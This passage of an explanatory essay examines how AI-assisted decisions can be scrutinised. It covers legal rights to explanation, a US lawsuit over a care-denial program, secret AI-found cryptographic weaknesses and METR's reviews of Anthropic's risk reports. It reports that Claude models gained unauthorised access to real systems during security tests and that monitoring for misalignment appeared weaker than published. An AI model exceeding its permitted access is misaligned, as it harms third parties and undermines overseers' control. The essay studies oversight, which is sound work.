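In Australia, a tool decides how much aged care support an older person qualifies for. Human assessors collect the information for every assessment, but they can't override the result, even when someone whose health has worsened gets a lower classification than before. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, but the lower house had not passed it by July 2026. That month, iTnews reported that people had made 834 requests for internal review.

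The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, gives people a right to an explanation when an institution relies on a "high-risk" AI system for a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the final choice. The institution must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include deciding who gets welfare benefits, a job or asylum. Institutions must also tell people when such a system is used on them, and keep its logs for at least six months.

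The duties on these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but changes agreed that year postponed them to December 2027. The right to an explanation will be less useful until then, because an institution that has kept no logs has little to base one on. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since a dispute as long as Elsbury's would last three times that long.

### Finding out through a lawsuit

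The United States has no general right of this kind, but its courts can force a company to hand over documents. Patients who lost their care after leaving hospital sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program whose output its staff had to follow to within 1%. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to produce its policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. The order covered particular kinds of documents for particular people, under conditions. Cofone points out that it did not require the company to publish the source code.

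Staff performance records may be more useful than the program's code. The code would show how the program predicted recovery times, but the records could show whether the company punished staff who departed from those predictions. An outsider needs that evidence to judge how much an AI's answer influenced a decision, and neither a register nor a right to an explanation is likely to provide it.

The lawsuit also alleges that about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean fewer than 200 appeals and about 180 reversals at most. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong is probably lower than nine-tenths. But if even a tenth of the other 99,800 were wrong, nearly 10,000 wrongful denials would have gone uncorrected. The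 company had both figures, and publishing them would have revealed no trade secret.

The order came years after the program went into use, and it benefits the patients' lawyers before it benefits the public. It also required a lawsuit by people who could claim that the program had denied them something they were entitled to.

### What Riverside's residents could demand

Suppose the hospital ministry were subject to each of these rules in turn.

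| Rule | What brings it into play | What residents could get |
|---|---|---|
| British freedom of information | A request for records that exist | The prompt and replies, unless the policy exemption applies |
| British algorithm register | A department's use of a tool within the register's scope | A general description of the tool |
| Australian publication scheme | Rules and practices for decisions that affect the public | At best, an account of how the ministry uses automation |
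| EU data-protection law | An automated decision about a person, using that person's data | Nothing |
| EU AI Act's right to an explanation | A high-risk system used for a decision about a person | Nothing |
| American court order | A lawsuit with a valid legal claim | Internal documents, if they can find grounds to sue |

A resident refused an ambulance by an automated system could have several of these rights, but one whose nearest emergency department closes on a model's advice has almost none, although the closure affects thousands more people. The model assessed hospitals, so it used no personal data about her, and no system made a decision about her. Freedom of information law is the only rule in the table that readily covers the official's conversation with the model, but it also contains the exemption from disclosure that best fits such a conversation.

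The difference makes some sense. A person who loses a benefit needs reasons to appeal, while people who dislike a closure can protest or vote against the government. Legislatures also have long experience of questioning ministers about policy. But MPs can question a minister about AI advice only if they know she received it, and none of the rules above would require her to mention it when she announced the closure.

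Enforcement is also weak where the rules do apply. HMRC was threatened with contempt proceedings only if it ignored the tribunal's final order, not for changing its position along the way. Britain's register rests on government policy, and there is no fine for a missing record. The AI Act provides for large fines but lets each country decide whether public authorities have to pay them. The American government has withheld even the text of its framework for early access to new models.

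The OAIC named the four agencies that disclosed their use of automation, so that others could copy them, but did not identify the other agencies in its ratings. Australian law does contain one unusual sanction, which bars an agency from disadvantaging someone under a rule it should have published if the person could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it. To use this protection, the person must first discover that the rule exists.

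## Can a decision be scrutinised when its grounds cannot be published?

A ministry that wanted to publish everything about the Riverside closure would still have to withhold some of it. Suppose the files the official gave the model included the three hospitals' plans for responding to a terrorist attack, which record where each hospital keeps its spare generators. Few residents would want those plans published. But the plans may have influenced the recommendation, and without them residents can't repeat the official's query exactly.

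### Good reasons for secrecy, and how institutions stretch them

Institutions that withhold records usually cite security, privacy, the risk that people will game the rules, trade secrets or the need for candid advice. Each is a valid reason to withhold some records at Riverside, but the ministry could stretch it to withhold many more.

| Reason | What the ministry could fairly withhold | How it could stretch the reason |
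|---|---|---|
| Security | The attack plans | Withholding the whole prompt because one attached file is sensitive |
| Privacy | Patients' records, and counts so small that neighbours could identify someone | Withholding the total of 4,000 serious cases, which identifies nobody |
| Gaming | A threshold that managers could meet by relabelling minor cases as serious | Withholding the threshold for good, even if no further closures are planned |
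| Trade secrets | The vendor's parameters and training methods | Withholding the prompt, which the ministry's own official wrote |
| Candid advice | An official's note on whether the minister would survive the closure | Withholding the model's replies |

The need to protect candour is a weaker reason for withholding an AI's advice than an official's. A language model has no career to protect, and its reply to a given prompt doesn't depend on whether the ministry later publishes it. The official's questions to the model deserve more protection than its replies, because she may stop asking awkward ones if she expects them to be published.

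Most of the abuses in the table involve using a good reason for withholding one item to withhold everything related to it. Residents can resist this by asking the ministry to explain, item by item, what harm publication would do. This works badly for security material, because the explanation can reveal the secret. Residents then have to take even the reason for secrecy on trust, unless someone they trust can examine the material for them.

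### A discovery that outsiders could not examine

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

American officials had already acted on the findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Everyone else had to decide, without knowing what was wrong with their encryption, whether to spend money replacing it.

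| What the companies announced | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses exist | Nothing | The whole claim |
| They don't affect the US post-quantum standards | The standards themselves, which are public | That the new findings don't apply to them |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | Whether any attacks come to light | That nobody else can exploit them yet |
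| Both companies will finish their own switch in the first half of 2027 | Which encryption their public websites use | Progress on their internal systems |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the discovery two days before the companies' announcement. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and outsiders can't tell whether its own cryptographers then reworked the mathematics or relied on the American account. The public has a second opinion only if they reworked it, because O'Neill would not count a repetition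 of the American account as a check.

The companies' rivalry is some evidence that the claim is true, since each has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. But both benefit if customers and investors believe their models can do such work. Their decision to bring their own switch forward by several years is better evidence because it costs them money.

Some companies knew more than the public did. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, who said that his company had received a briefing and couldn't yet share all the details. In *Digital security*, Gongora reports that someone on X asked Prince what was affected, and he replied that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two widely used systems. The public had no way to test this broad hint, and Prince's company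 sells security.

Anthropic publishes some of its work on cryptography. In July it published two weaknesses that its researchers had found using an earlier model, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither affected any system in use. This makes the company's reason for secrecy in December more credible, but it also means that the findings the public can examine are the ones that matter least.

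People can sometimes prove a claim like this without revealing their method. As Gongora explains, some current cryptography relies on the fact that multiplying two very large prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from the product. Someone who claimed to have a fast way of recovering them could ask a sceptic to choose two primes and send only the product. With tiny numbers, the sceptic might send 8,633 and get back 89 and 97. The sceptic could check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, but would learn nothing about how the claimant found them.

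A public test of this kind would have shown attackers which algorithm to study, whatever the December findings concern. It also works only for weaknesses that someone can exploit today. A discovery that cut the time for an attack from a trillion years to a million would matter to cryptographers, but nobody could demonstrate the attack.

The public had less need than usual to check the claim, because the recommended action made sense anyway. Governments already wanted organisations to switch, and the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. If the companies had exaggerated, organisations that followed the advice would have replaced their encryption earlier than necessary. If the ministry followed a bad recommendation, by contrast, Riverside's residents would lose an emergency department.

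### What a proof checker establishes

On 30 November, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published four papers on results that an internal Claude model found in lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new post-quantum standards. One paper described a theoretical quantum attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. This time anyone could read the argument, and Anthropic had also written the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

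A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. Readers who run it don't need to trust Anthropic or the model, or follow the proof themselves. But the checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions.

The figures from the ministry's disclosure show how little this can mean. Suppose someone asked a checker to confirm that, if those figures are right, closing Riverside adds fewer patient-minutes than closing Hillcrest:

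4,000 × (25 − 10) < 4,500 × (24 − 10).

The checker would accept this because 60,000 is less than 63,000. Even after the ambulance driver's 50-minute journey, it would still accept the proof, because the theorem assumes the journey takes 25 minutes. Someone could also define "harm" as patient-minutes for serious cases and get a machine-checked proof that closing Riverside does less harm than closing Hillcrest. A resident with a broken wrist could reject that definition even though the proof is correct.

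A proof with bad assumptions can pass the checker and still be worthless. If one of the ministry's files lists the journey as 25 minutes and another lists it as 30, assuming both are correct implies that 25 equals 30. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker would also accept a proof from these assumptions that the ministry should close Northgate.

People therefore still had to work out what Anthropic's theorems meant for real systems. A theorem about how the computation needed for an attack grows as keys get longer doesn't show how much is needed against the keys people use. An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, studied the question and found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards involved. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue their move to post-quantum methods. On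 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, announced that it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky as saying that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has about 300 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

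Lyubashevsky works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards. IBM would be embarrassed if the algorithms failed, but he also knows them better than almost anyone. Because the papers are public, a cryptographer with no ties to IBM can redo the panel's estimate and announce any mistake. If the papers had been secret, the public would have had to weigh his expertise against his interests without that independent check.

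A checked proof can also leave everyone unsure why the result holds. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians accept the theorem, but many complained that the proof didn't explain why four colours are enough. Understanding why an attack on cryptography works has practical value, because it helps people predict how much someone could improve the attack.

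### What METR saw in the unpublished report

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims nobody intended) was low as of July. The company withheld parts of the report from the public but let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read the internal version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the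 public evidence suggested.

Even a careful reader who had only the public evidence would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. The public still can't see the examples, so it can't judge how weak the monitoring is or whether METR overreacted, but it does know that the published evidence makes the monitoring look stronger than it is.

Preparing records for an outsider can expose problems before the outsider reads anything. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. It had found them by using an AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed.

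The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This result depends on Claude's judgement of records about Claude models, so it would be useful for an outside reviewer to read a random sample of those records.

METR got much more access for a second review, published in November, of the risk that AI will speed up AI research dangerously. Anthropic supplied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

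Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was speeding up the research were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

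McCandlish's argument combines trade secrecy with safety. If a passage would help both a reckless developer and a careful competitor, readers can't tell which reason led the company to remove it. METR had read the redacted passages, so a reviewer in its position could at least estimate how many redactions safety alone would justify.

### Conditions for scrutiny by proxy

When the public can't examine the grounds for a decision, it has to rely on reviewers who can. The value of their approval depends on the terms on which they work.

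A reviewer invited by the company under review, as METR was by Anthropic, has a reason to be gentle if it wants another invitation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four AI companies, METR explained that its need for good relations with them had shaped the process. Companies could withdraw without publicity, METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims. Reviewers have less to lose by being blunt if a court, a legislature or the people affected choose them. In the Austrian credit case, the disputed information goes to a court or a data-protection authority, which the company didn't choose.

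Reviewers also need to select their own evidence. For the October review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They could find weak arguments in it, but not facts its writers had left out. Similarly, a reviewer who received only the minister's memo about Riverside would not learn of the two replies that recommended Hillcrest.

A company may also control what reviewers can publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments. But a right of veto affects how readers should interpret every review that appears. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and blocks three of the critical ones. Readers then see seven reviews, six of them favourable, so the approval rate appears to be 86% instead of 60%. The November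 terms were better in this respect. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether findings depended heavily on the missing information. Reviewers should also be free to announce that a company has blocked a review or ended their access.

Dissent can inform the public only if it is published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In May METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on what had changed during the process. Panel members who disagree should likewise publish their own opinions, because a single agreed text can hide a three-to-two split.

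Finally, secrecy should have an end date. Researchers who find a flaw in software often tell its maker privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. That would be far too short for the December findings, because replacing the world's encryption takes years. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date or condition for releasing their methods. They could have tied publication to a stage of the replacement and let someone else decide on any extension.

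An institution can also publish a hash of the record, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, so that it can later prove it hasn't altered the record. The string reveals practically nothing about a long document, but changing one comma in the document produces a completely different string. When the institution releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match doesn't show that the file was truthful or complete when the hash was published.

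### Reviewers as another small group

When reviewers examine a decision's secret grounds on the public's behalf, some of the influence moves to them from the people who hold the secret. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

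SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that people would normally see a conflict of interest if an accountant had lived with or dated the people being audited. The bank comparison is also weak because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

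METR criticised Anthropic in May and October, which is evidence that it does not approve whatever it sees. But it also admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of the pilot report, which suggests that the pressure has some effect. Confidentiality also limits who can correct a reviewer's mistakes. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. A colleague who might have spotted an error may therefore never see the evidence.

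Having several reviewers helps if they have different reasons to be biased. Suppose each has a 40% chance of missing a serious problem or keeping quiet about it. If three reviewers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6%. But suppose all three depend on the company's goodwill, and for that reason they all keep quiet 20% of the time. The rest of the time, each independently has a 25% chance of missing the problem. Each reviewer still fails 40% of the time, but all three now fail together about 21% of the time. Adding more reviewers who depend on the same company can't bring that below 20%.

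Adding reviewers also adds people who might leak the secret. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it, going from one reviewer to three raises the risk from 2% to about 6%. That might be too high if the secret is a weakness in the world's encryption, but it is easier to accept if the secret is the location of some generators.

For the attack plans, the ministry could let Riverside's campaigners choose one reviewer, Hillcrest's campaigners another and the national auditor a third. The reviewers would read the entire prompt and run the model many times both with and without the plans. If Riverside came out ahead equally often in both sets of runs, they could announce that the plans had made no noticeable difference, and residents could repeat the query with the published files alone. If the result changed, the reviewers could announce that too without revealing where any hospital keeps its generators,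 but residents would have to trust their judgement on whether the plans *should* have mattered.
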